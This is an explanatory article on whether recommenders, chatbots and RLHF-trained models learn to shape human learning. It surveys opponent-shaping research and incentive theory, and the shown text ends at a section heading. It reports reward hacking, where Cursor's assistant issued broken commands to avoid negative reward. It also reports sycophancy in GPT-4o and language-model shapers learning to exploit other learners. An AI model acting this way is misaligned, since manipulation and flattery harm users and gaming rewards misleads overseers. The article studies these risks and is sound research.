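# Can AI systems learn to shape how people learn? Recommenders, assistants and human feedback

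## What it means for an AI system to shape how people learn

Many AI systems and their users learn from each other. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts, videos or products each user sees, adjusts to what users click. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT adjusts, more slowly and less directly, to how people rate its answers and react to them. Users adjust as well. For example, a viewer might acquire a taste for cooking videos, and a student might get used to asking an assistant before thinking. Shaping means acting to change what another learner comes to do, believe or want, beyond its next response. The worry is that a system could come to shape people because its training rewards the result.

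The term "shape" comes from opponent shaping, a line of research on artificial agents that steer each other's learning, but the idea is older. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that predictions about society tend to influence what they predict, which economics and finance have had to take into account. Machine learning developed around pattern recognition, where a classifier's output does not change whether a photograph shows a cat, whereas a recommender's output can change the person reading the feed.

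### Reward, policy and horizon

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

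A system's horizon is how far into the future its training counts rewards. Suppose a video app earns rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, …, one for each clip it shows. A myopic system trains on r₁ alone, so all that matters is whether the viewer watches this clip. A system with a longer horizon trains on the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, so a clip that does poorly today can still increase the total if it gives the viewer a new interest that keeps them watching next month. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses addiction as an example, arguing that no recommender can addict a user in one step, but a capable enough system that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually.

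Psychologists also use reinforcement learning to describe people. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model of how laboratory rats adjust their lever-pressing to earn food. It fitted the model to the posting of 2,696 Twitter users, with likes in place of food and the time between posts in place of pressing speed. Of the seven models tested, the best combined reinforcement learning (someone whose post draws more likes than expected tends to post again sooner) with habit. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) had already tested for reward learning in over one million posts. The likes in these studies came from other users, so the studies don't measure the effect of ranking algorithms. They do suggest that people learn from rewards in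 a fairly literal sense and partly stop responding to them once a habit has formed.

### Three loops

**The feed and its viewer.** When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows and adds others that a search model finds elsewhere on the site. A neural network then takes in the person's recent likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen reactions, among them a like, a reply, a click, a pause to read, a block and a report. As X (2026) describes it, the final score is a weighted sum:

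score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The system shows the person the highest-scoring posts, then adds their reactions to the history it uses for the next round of estimates.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) shows most clearly how fast a model can learn from such reactions. In the paper, engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describe a recommendation system that logs each click or like and combines it with the data it had about the user and the item at the time to make a training example. A training machine learns from these examples as they arrive, and every few minutes it sends the user- and item-specific parameters that have changed to the machines serving the feed.

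Viewers learn from what a recommender shows them. ByteDance's engineers designed their system to update rapidly because a user's interest can move to another topic within minutes. They treat these shifts as external changes that the model has to keep up with. But click logs don't record whether a viewer's new interest in sourdough came from baking at home or from watching forty sourdough videos. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review, distinguishes two kinds of feedback loop, following a classification by Pagan and colleagues. In a model feedback loop, the system retrains on data that its own selections produced, so its picture of the user gets narrower even if the user never changes. In an individual feedback loop, the user's preferences change in response to the recommendations. Shaping concerns individual loops, but the review deals mainly with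 model loops.

A student who uses a chatbot for essays learns how to phrase requests and which parts of the work to hand over. She may also learn some history and get worse at outlining. Her feedback is whether the answers seem to work, and the learning can continue for months.

The AI system can change through memory and through retraining, which work at very different speeds. Some chatbots remember past conversations, so the user meets a meaningfully different chatbot at interaction 500 than at interaction 10, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a conceptual proposal with no new data. This fits the chatbot to the user but involves no reward, so memory alone does not reward the system for changing the user. Rewards enter when the company retrains the model. OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the first year after launch.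 By contrast, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding assistant that the software company Cursor can retrain and redeploy as often as every five hours. The team converts users' responses into rewards and checks new versions partly by how often the assistant's edits stay in the code and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor had used the approach before on Tab, its autocomplete model, and called rolling out new models through the day unusual.

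Frequent retraining does not by itself make a system optimize for long-term effects. Cursor's assistant usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A habit that a programmer forms over six months may well raise the assistant's later rewards, but those rewards come too late to be attributed to the suggestion that started the habit.

**The rater and the next model.** A rater is anyone whose judgment of an output is used in training, whether a paid annotator or a user who presses thumbs up. Raters became important because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model,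 a second model that predicts the ratings. Then they have the language model generate many answers, score each with the reward model, and update the language model towards higher-scoring answers. The most common type of reward model gives each answer a number and is trained so that the difference between two answers' numbers predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other.

The raters are usually absent during that last step. A reward model stands in for them and normally stays fixed while the language model trains. Within one round, the language model can gain reward from mistakes that raters already make, because the reward model will have copied them, but it can't alter the raters' judgment because it has no contact with them. That becomes possible only over several rounds, when people who have spent weeks reading the model's answers supply the ratings used to train its successor.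 Rounds can follow each other quickly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) already describes updating both the reward model and the policy every week. The loop has also become somewhat less important since then. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of today's training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without a rater's judgment.

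### What counts as shaping

Suppose a shopper buys a more expensive kettle because of a summary of customer reviews. If she shops the next week exactly as she would have without reading it, that was one-off persuasion. If the summary also left her believing that price signals quality, and so changed her later choices, it would be a candidate for shaping because its effect persisted.

A system can cause a lasting change in a person without shaping how they learn. Drivers who own a satnav stop memorising routes, which is a lasting change in a skill, and the satnav caused it. But the device would give the same directions whether or not its owner's memory faded, so this is ordinary adaptation to a tool. The definition of shaping includes the words "so as to" in order to exclude such cases, and we can define that phrase without guessing at a machine's mental states. Carroll and colleagues cite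 a proposal by Kenton and colleagues that treats something as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. The corresponding test for shaping is whether the system would behave differently after retraining if the change in the person no longer increased its reward. The satnav fails this test because its directions would stay the same.

Teaching passes that test and is a form of shaping. An app that orders a pupil's mathematics exercises to improve her results works by changing what she knows, and Carroll and colleagues observe that it would be useless if it did not aim to do so. Teaching differs from manipulation in that the pupil wants the change or benefits from it. Because the mechanism can be the same in both cases, evidence that a system shapes people is not enough to show that it does anything bad.

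Exploiting a fixed weakness is the hardest case to distinguish from shaping. It means gaining reward from an error people already make, without changing how they judge or choose later. Supermarkets put sweets by the till because tired shoppers grab them, and this can work for years without making shoppers any fonder of sweets. Clickbait may work the same way, and a feed that optimizes only for immediate reward can learn to promote it.

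There is some useful mathematics for this distinction in *Performative Power* (2022), a study of how far a firm's predictions can move the people they concern. Write θ for the settings of the firm's model, ℓ(θ; z) for the model's error on a person z, and D(θ) for the population as it behaves once the model is in use. After deployment the firm faces the average error

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(θ; z) over people z drawn from D(θ)

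and θ appears in it twice. A firm that is only learning takes the population as given and looks for the θ that predicts it best. A firm that is steering also takes into account that a different θ produces a different population, and it may pick the θ that makes people easier to predict. The best result from steering is always at least as good as the best from learning, because steering minimises the error that the firm will actually face. The sweets by the till are learning in this sense. How much a firm could gain by steering depends on how far its predictions can move people, and where they hardly move anyone there is little to gain.

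In practice, exploiting a fixed weakness and shaping how people learn both raise clicks, so a rise in clicks does not show which one is at work. Comparing new users with long-term users can help. Exploiting a fixed weakness should work about as well on someone who joined yesterday as on someone with a year of exposure, whereas shaping should work better as exposure builds up. The clearest sign of shaping is investment, which means accepting less reward now in order to change a learner and gain more later. For example, a feed might keep showing beginners' chess videos to someone who mostly skips them, because people who are repeatedly shown these videos tend to become heavy viewers of chess. Optimizing only for immediate reward would give a system no reason to keep showing them.

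### Manipulation, and shaping that nobody intends

Shaping sits close to manipulation, on which philosophers do not agree even for human beings. Carroll and colleagues do not try to settle the definition. They describe four elements that a definition might draw on:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would raise the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its influence serves an objective. They are explicit that this is no claim about minds or moral status.
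- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

None of the four elements (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) is simple. An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation, since data may be scarce or training may settle on another strategy, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate by chance. A definition that leaves out intent would count such accidents as manipulation, but one that includes it requires a way to measure intent, and no agreed method exists. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. People's politics and tastes drift without any recommender, so calling a particular drift harmful requires saying what would have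 happened otherwise and which outcome is better.

Shaping is the broader idea, because it need not be covert or harmful. This makes it easier to look for, since one need not decide whether a change is good for people before asking whether training rewards a system for causing it.

An AI system can also shape how people learn without anyone planning it, because training strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded training examples in which Cursor's coding assistant had issued an invalid command. The assistant then learned, without any engineer intending it, to issue broken commands on tasks where it would probably fail, since these never drew a negative reward. That loophole was in the data pipeline, but a user's judgment can also be a loophole. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as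 an additional reward signal, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, that is, inclined to please people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this and that the user ratings had probably amplified it. People can give flattery a thumbs up without the model having changed them, so a fixed weakness in users explains the episode at least as well as shaping does. But the episode does show that a company can reward a way of treating people that it never chose. Carroll and colleagues add that models can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing, with no reward involved.

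### Three questions for the evidence

For a claim that an AI system has learned to shape people, three things have to hold:

1. The system's behaviour changed the person beyond the moment.
2. Training rewarded the system for that change.
3. The system learned to bring the change about.

The satnav meets only the first condition. To show that a system meets it, a study has to compare people who had the system with similar people who did not, and check again later, preferably when people are no longer using the system. The second condition concerns the training set-up, including which signals count and over what period. For example, a feed might make its viewers more partisan, and partisans might click more, but training would not reward the system for that change if each update counted only the next click. The third condition concerns the trained system, and requires some sign that its behaviour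 depends on the change leading to more reward.

Hardly any study can reach all three. Carroll and colleagues sort the possible experiments by whether the system is deployed or a toy and whether the people are real or simulated. Audits of deployed systems with real users are the most realistic, but outsiders rarely get access, and the effects may take months to appear. In a simulation, researchers can see every reward and run the system for as long as they like, but the simulated people may not change the way real people do. Laboratory studies have real participants, but they usually last about an hour and use a system far simpler than the ones participants use at home.

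## How artificial agents steer each other's learning

Researchers have mostly studied shaping in simple games between computer programs. They call this field opponent shaping, even when the players' interests partly agree. Most of the field's methods start from a puzzle about cooperation.

### Why two naive learners end up defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with player 1's score first:

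| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get −2 each where two cooperators would get −1.

In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, so even selfish players can have a reason to cooperate. The best-known strategy for encouraging cooperation is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who defects against it gains a point in that round but then loses points to the retaliation.

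Naive learners, which improve their own reward while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, rarely learn to cooperate. In this experiment each agent's policy was five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The numbers start out random, so on average the other agent's next move depends little on what the learner has just done. Cooperating then brings nothing in return, and each update moves the learner towards defection. The other agent is learning the same way, and once it defects in nearly every situation, defecting is the best reply. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners finished with an average of −1.98 per round. Each update improved an agent's reward against the other's current policy but didn't account for the fact that this policy was about to change.

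### Looking one step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, adds the missing piece. Write θ1 and θ2 for the adjustable numbers in the two agents' policies, and V1(θ1, θ2) and V2(θ1, θ2) for the total reward each agent can expect. A naive learner repeats the update

θ1 ← θ1 + δ ∇θ1V1(θ1, θ2)

where the gradient ∇θ1V1 is the direction in which a small change to θ1 raises V1 fastest, and δ is the size of the step. If agent 2 is a naive learner as well, its next step will be η∇θ2V2(θ1, θ2), with its own step size η. LOLA maximises agent 1's reward as it will be after that step:

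V1(θ1, θ2 + η∇θ2V2(θ1, θ2))

For a small step, this is roughly V1(θ1, θ2) plus the step multiplied by ∇θ2V1, which is what agent 1 gains as agent 2 moves. Taking the gradient with respect to θ1, and counting only agent 1's influence on the direction of agent 2's step, gives the LOLA update:

θ1 ← θ1 + δ ∇θ1V1 + δη (∇θ2V1)ᵀ ∇θ1∇θ2V2

The new term is the product of two factors. The first, ∇θ2V1, measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes. The second, ∇θ1∇θ2V2, measures how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. If either factor is zero, the term is zero and LOLA is the same as naive learning.

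A small example shows what the extra term does. Let

V1 = 2θ2 − θ1²/2  and  V2 = −(θ2 − θ1)²/2

so agent 1 does better the higher θ2 is and pays a cost for moving θ1 away from zero, while agent 2 does best by matching θ1. Start θ2 at 0 and let η = 0.5.

A naive agent 1 takes θ2 as given. It can affect only the cost, so it sets θ1 = 0. Agent 2 already matches that, so θ2 doesn't change, and agent 1 gets 0.

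A shaper works out that agent 2's next step will be 0.5 × (θ1 − 0), or half of θ1. Its reward after the step will be 2 × 0.5θ1 − θ1²/2, which is highest at θ1 = 1. The move costs it 0.5. It also draws the learner from 0 to 0.5, which is worth 1, so the shaper nets 0.5. (The LOLA formula gives the same answer: the ordinary gradient is −θ1, the extra term is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, and they cancel at θ1 = 1.)

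The shaper gives up immediate reward to influence what agent 2 does next. In the round before agent 2 has moved, the shaper's reward is −0.5, compared with 0 for the naive agent.

How much agent 1 should give up now for later gains depends on how many rounds count. Suppose it has to pick one value of θ1 and keep it while agent 2 goes on learning. The best value is 0 if only one round counts, 0.5 for two rounds and about 1.6 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of rounds grows.

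In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can steer the other's learning towards cooperation by cooperating mainly after the other has cooperated. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to do this on their own. They averaged −1.06 per round and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners do together, so in this case the naive learner also gained from being shaped.

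LOLA's formula, however, requires the other agent's parameters and reward function, and it assumes that the other agent learns naively. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without access to the parameters in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid. An agent earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. With access to each other's parameters, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from each other's moves, this fell to around 60%.

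LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, and it can do badly when that assumption is wrong. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without adapting in turn. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Whoever swerves loses a little, but both lose 100 if neither does. A LOLA agent tends to drive straight on to teach the other to swerve. This works against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other scored about −86 on average.

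### Shaping over many updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) replaces LOLA's formula with trial and error over many episodes. In the paper's method, M-FOS, each episode of the original game counts as a single move in a second game. The shaper picks a policy for the episode, the other agent learns from the episode and updates, and the shaper picks again. The shaper's reward is the sum of its rewards over all the episodes, 100 of them in the prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn which sequences of policies earn high rewards, without calculating the other agent's gradient or knowing its learning rule.

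With the longer horizon, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, better than mutual cooperation. The learner averaged −2.14, worse than mutual defection. It would have scored at least −2 if it had defected in every round and learned nothing. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion, which takes most of the gains but still leaves the learner better off cooperating. The learner's updates were too small to reach the best reply in one step, so M-FOS kept changing its policy before the learner had fully adapted.

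Speeding up the learner only partly helped it. Lu and colleagues built a variant of the learner that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute a near-perfect reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 by settling on extortion, and the best reply to extortion is to cooperate.

Some of the headline results are less solid than they look, because the paper reports the better of two training methods for each opponent. M-FOS exploited the naive learner with both methods. It beat LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm (−0.73 against −2.09), but the two tied at about −1 when it was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS also has direct access to the other agent's current policy. In the Coin Game it observes only how the other agent played, and it still beat a naive learner by 44 points to −25.

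*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) summarises work on M-FOS as showing that training against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other leads to reciprocity. The cooperation in these experiments therefore seems to come from each agent being able to shape the other, since an agent has much less incentive to cooperate when its opponent cannot shape it back.

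M-FOS uses one policy to play the game and another to steer the learner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single policy is enough. Its method, Shaper, is one neural network with two kinds of memory. "History" covers the current episode and lets the shaper answer a defection with a defection. "Context" covers every episode with the current learner, so it records how the learner has been changing. The network's parameters stay fixed until the end of a trial, which is a full series of episodes with one learner, so during the trial the shaper can adapt only through memory. Without memory, it would be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a learner would soon find the reply to any fixed preference for rock.

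Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with the Good Shepherd, an earlier method with no such memory, by training each against naive learners:

| Game | Shaper / learner | Good Shepherd / learner |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 4.63 / −3.35 | 5.44 / −4.17 |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 22.44 / 21.49 | 16.16 / 24.35 |
| Matching pennies on a grid | 0.14 / −0.14 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Memory should matter most in this game, and the method without memory gained nothing. In the Coin Game, however, that method did better than Shaper. Khan and colleagues conclude that simple strategies are enough to shape a learner in the Coin Game, which makes success there weak evidence that an agent is tracking how another one learns.

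### Reciprocity as a training rule

Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, gets a similar effect from a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. The "advantage" of a move is how much better it turns out than the average for that situation. Standard training makes moves with a high advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

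A*ₜ = A1ₜ + βγ (sum of agent 1's earlier advantages, discounted) × A2ₜ

where A2ₜ is the advantage to agent 2, γ discounts the future, and β sets how strongly the agent tries to shape.

Suppose βγ = 1 and a move lowers agent 1's score by one point and raises agent 2's by one. If agent 1 has done well so far, with earlier advantages adding up to 2, the adjusted value is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, and training makes the move more likely. If the earlier advantages add up to −2, the adjusted value is −1 − 2 × 1 = −3, and training makes the move less likely. Agents trained this way played something very close to tit-for-tat, although that strategy isn't written into the formula.

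Duque and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the other agent learns to maximise its own reward and that it picks moves more often the more reward it expects from them. They also prove that LOLA's update has the same basic form under certain conditions. The new rule can work in larger environments because it avoids LOLA's second derivatives, which are noisy and take a lot of computation to estimate. It still needs an estimate of A2ₜ, what the other agent stands to gain. In their experiments, a second network learned this from the other agent's actual rewards. In a bargaining game where each side's valuations are normally private, they made the valuations public because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary ones.

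Most uses so far have been cooperative. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. They had to multiply the effectiveness of that spending by 70 before self-interest clearly conflicted with the common good. With that change, agents using Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents trained with standard methods. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used the same algorithm to train language models towards cooperative strategies that are also hard to exploit.

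### Language models that shape and are shaped

Most of these agents were small networks built for one game. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) asked whether language models could also steer each other's learning. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each copy received a description of the game and the result of the last round, and responded with a single token such as "C" or "D".

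In ShapeLLM, an episode lasted 20 rounds and a trial lasted five episodes. The learner updated after every episode to raise its reward within an episode. The shaper updated only at the end of a trial, to raise its total reward over all five episodes, so its training counted rewards that came after the learner had changed. The shaper's prompt also included a tally, kept across episodes, of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial (for example, both players cooperating). The shaper had no access to the learner's parameters or gradients. ShapeLLM resembles Shaper, but text in the prompt replaces the network's memory.

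After training, each pair played 100 games. The average rewards per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 / 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 / 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

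In this prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator scores 0. A score of 3.96 means the shaper defected almost every time while the learner kept cooperating. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, and two naive learners in the same set-up did learn to defect.

The shaper took some time to reach this point. Both agents cooperated a lot at the start of training. The shaper then cut its own cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally let it fall towards zero. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper ended up with at least 3.95 against all of them, but it kept cooperating for longer with those that started out less cooperative. They interpret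 this as the shaper having to offer such learners a longer incentive before it could exploit them.

In Chicken, the shaper became aggressive early and forced the learner to swerve. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is the safe choice. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hare, but with a shaper present, every pair learned to hunt stag.

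How shaping affects the learner depends heavily on the shaper's reward. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Every run then ended in cooperation, and the learner's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Another attempt to make the shaper benevolent, which set its reward to the sum of both players' rewards, changed the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

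Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won just because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a tally of the outcomes in the current episode. The tally made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the agent with the tally seemed to gain an advantage, but this reversed when the researchers changed the labels for the other agent's moves, which altered how the two tended to start. So a tally alone doesn't produce the shaper's advantage. However, the tally was reset after every episode, and the agent using it was trained on single episodes, so the test can't separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from that of its longer horizon.

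The experiment has other limitations. Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, partly because results with the default settings varied widely from run to run. They tested one small model, in games with two moves, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. Conversation might make shaping easier, or it might help the learner notice and object. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can learn to change how another one learns, using only its moves in the game and a record of what happened.

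### When steering is guaranteed and when it can fail

Experiments like these show that shaping worked against particular learners. A separate line of theory covers what a player can guarantee against a whole class of them. In this theory, an "optimizer" tries to steer a "learner" that uses a no-regret algorithm. Over many rounds, such an algorithm does about as well on average as the best single action it could have picked in hindsight. This guarantee leaves room for steering because the comparison holds the optimizer's moves fixed, without accounting for how the optimizer might have played if the learner had behaved differently.

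If the optimizer plays the same mixture of moves in every round, a no-regret learner will drift towards the best reply to that mixture. The optimizer can therefore choose the mixture that gives it the highest payoff once the learner has adapted, and keep playing it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the optimizer's payoff there the Stackelberg value. In the example with θ1 and θ2, the optimizer reaches this equilibrium by setting θ1 = 2 and waiting for the learner to adjust, and its payoff eventually becomes 2 per round.

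*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) traces the problem to Braverman and colleagues, who studied a seller facing a no-regret buyer in an auction. Deng and colleagues then showed in 2019 that, under mild conditions, an optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value on average in any finite two-player game. Against many kinds of learner, the optimizer can't do better, according to *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024).

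These results assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues proved that without this knowledge, no method of steering works against every no-regret learner. They construct two games that are identical for the optimizer and differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any algorithm the optimizer uses, there is a no-regret learner against which it falls short of the Stackelberg value in one of the games, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This holds even if the optimizer knows that it is in one of those two games. It could steer successfully if it knew which one, but a no-regret learner can make a limited number of poor moves and use them to hide its payoffs.

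The learner that defeats the optimizer may be one designed to do so, so this result doesn't show that learners are usually safe. More ordinary learning rules reveal the learner's payoffs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a learner with two actions always shifts towards whichever would have done better against the optimizer's last move. The optimizer can play a half-and-half mixture, observe which way the learner shifts, and then try other mixtures, halving the range each time until it finds the point where the learner's preference flips. It then settles on a mixture slightly to the safe side of that point, because an exactly indifferent learner might choose the wrong action. In their other example, the optimizer knows the learner's update rule and step size, and can then work out the learner's payoffs closely enough from its reactions, even when those reactions are noisy.

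In both cases a rough estimate is enough if the optimizer can get it in a small fraction of the total rounds. The optimizer again gives up some early reward for a later gain, this time by using those rounds to gather information.

The lay summary of *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* mentions personalised recommendation platforms as one setting where algorithms and people learn from each other, but the paper's theorems cover two players whose payoffs never change. The learners in the experiments above also have fixed payoffs. A shaper can change what such a learner does and expects, but not the rewards it tries to maximise, so none of this work shows one agent changing another's preferences.

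### What shaping requires

Taken together, the methods and theorems suggest six conditions for shaping, which people may meet only in part:

1. The other agent keeps learning during the interaction, and the shaper's behaviour affects what it learns.
2. The shaper gets more reward when the other agent changes in the right direction.
3. The shaper's training counts rewards that arrive after the change. LOLA looks one update ahead, ShapeLLM's trials span five episodes, and M-FOS's run to 100 in the prisoner's dilemma.
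4. The shaper has some information about how the other agent learns or what it is after. This can be its parameters, an estimate of its payoffs, or a record of its behaviour that spans several updates.
5. The shaper gets enough practice, with the same learner or with similar ones, to discover which early sacrifices pay off later.
6. For exploitation in particular, the other agent doesn't shape back. When both sides can shape, they often end up cooperating, though LOLA's crashes in Chicken show that they can also do each other a lot of damage.

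## When training rewards a system for changing people

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that training a system only on immediate reward can fail to prevent shaping, even when nobody changes the reward. Such training seems like a simple safeguard because a shaper accepts less reward now to gain more later.

Krueger and colleagues start with a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by steering its users as well as by learning about them. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. In a news feed, readers with unusual tastes might leave, or the readers who stay might change their tastes. Both make prediction easier, but only the second changes a person. Such shifts can also be welcome. When a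 collision alarm works well, drivers brake and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. It is *pursued* if the trained learner shows the behaviour. For example, an image classifier would score higher if it memorised the answers to its final test, so the incentive to memorise them is always present. Developers hide this incentive by keeping the test images out of training.

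These distinctions make negative results hard to interpret. If a recommender doesn't change its users' tastes, the incentive to change them may be hidden, or the recommender may be too weak to act on it, in which case a stronger one might. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive that training revealed.

### Two tests for a short-sighted learner

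In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other stops varying on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes all the error caused by the other number's randomness one step later. A learner passes if it keeps guessing zero.

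The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only points from the current step, so it should defect. Cooperation is a bad sign here because it means training has revealed an incentive the designers meant to hide.

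Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward stayed the same, and each learner still counted only the reward from the current step. But with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests.

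The selection step explains much of this. Each learner's own updates push it towards defection, but population-based training compares scores at the end of an interval, after earlier moves have had their effects. By then a steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −½, so training copies the cooperator. This resembles M-FOS, where an outer learner also learns from what happens across many inner updates, except that here nobody intended to build a shaper.

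A longer horizon can't be the whole explanation, because some populations failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and so is collecting the benefit. To separate these explanations, they ran two further experiments. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. In the second, they used no outer loop, only Q-learning, which here amounts to averaging the rewards that followed each action. Since the learner usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly earned it 0 and defection −½. When it started in a state of cooperation with one made-up memory of a bad defection, it settled on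 cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. Without this artificial start, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so the next learner to arrive benefits from whatever the previous one did to that copy. This reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

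A company could set up an outer loop of this kind without noticing. If it trains a feed on clicks but keeps whichever version retained the most users over a month, it selects for effects that the training didn't measure. Companies compare far fewer versions than these experiments did, with much noisier scores, so this selection pressure may be weak.

### A simulated news feed

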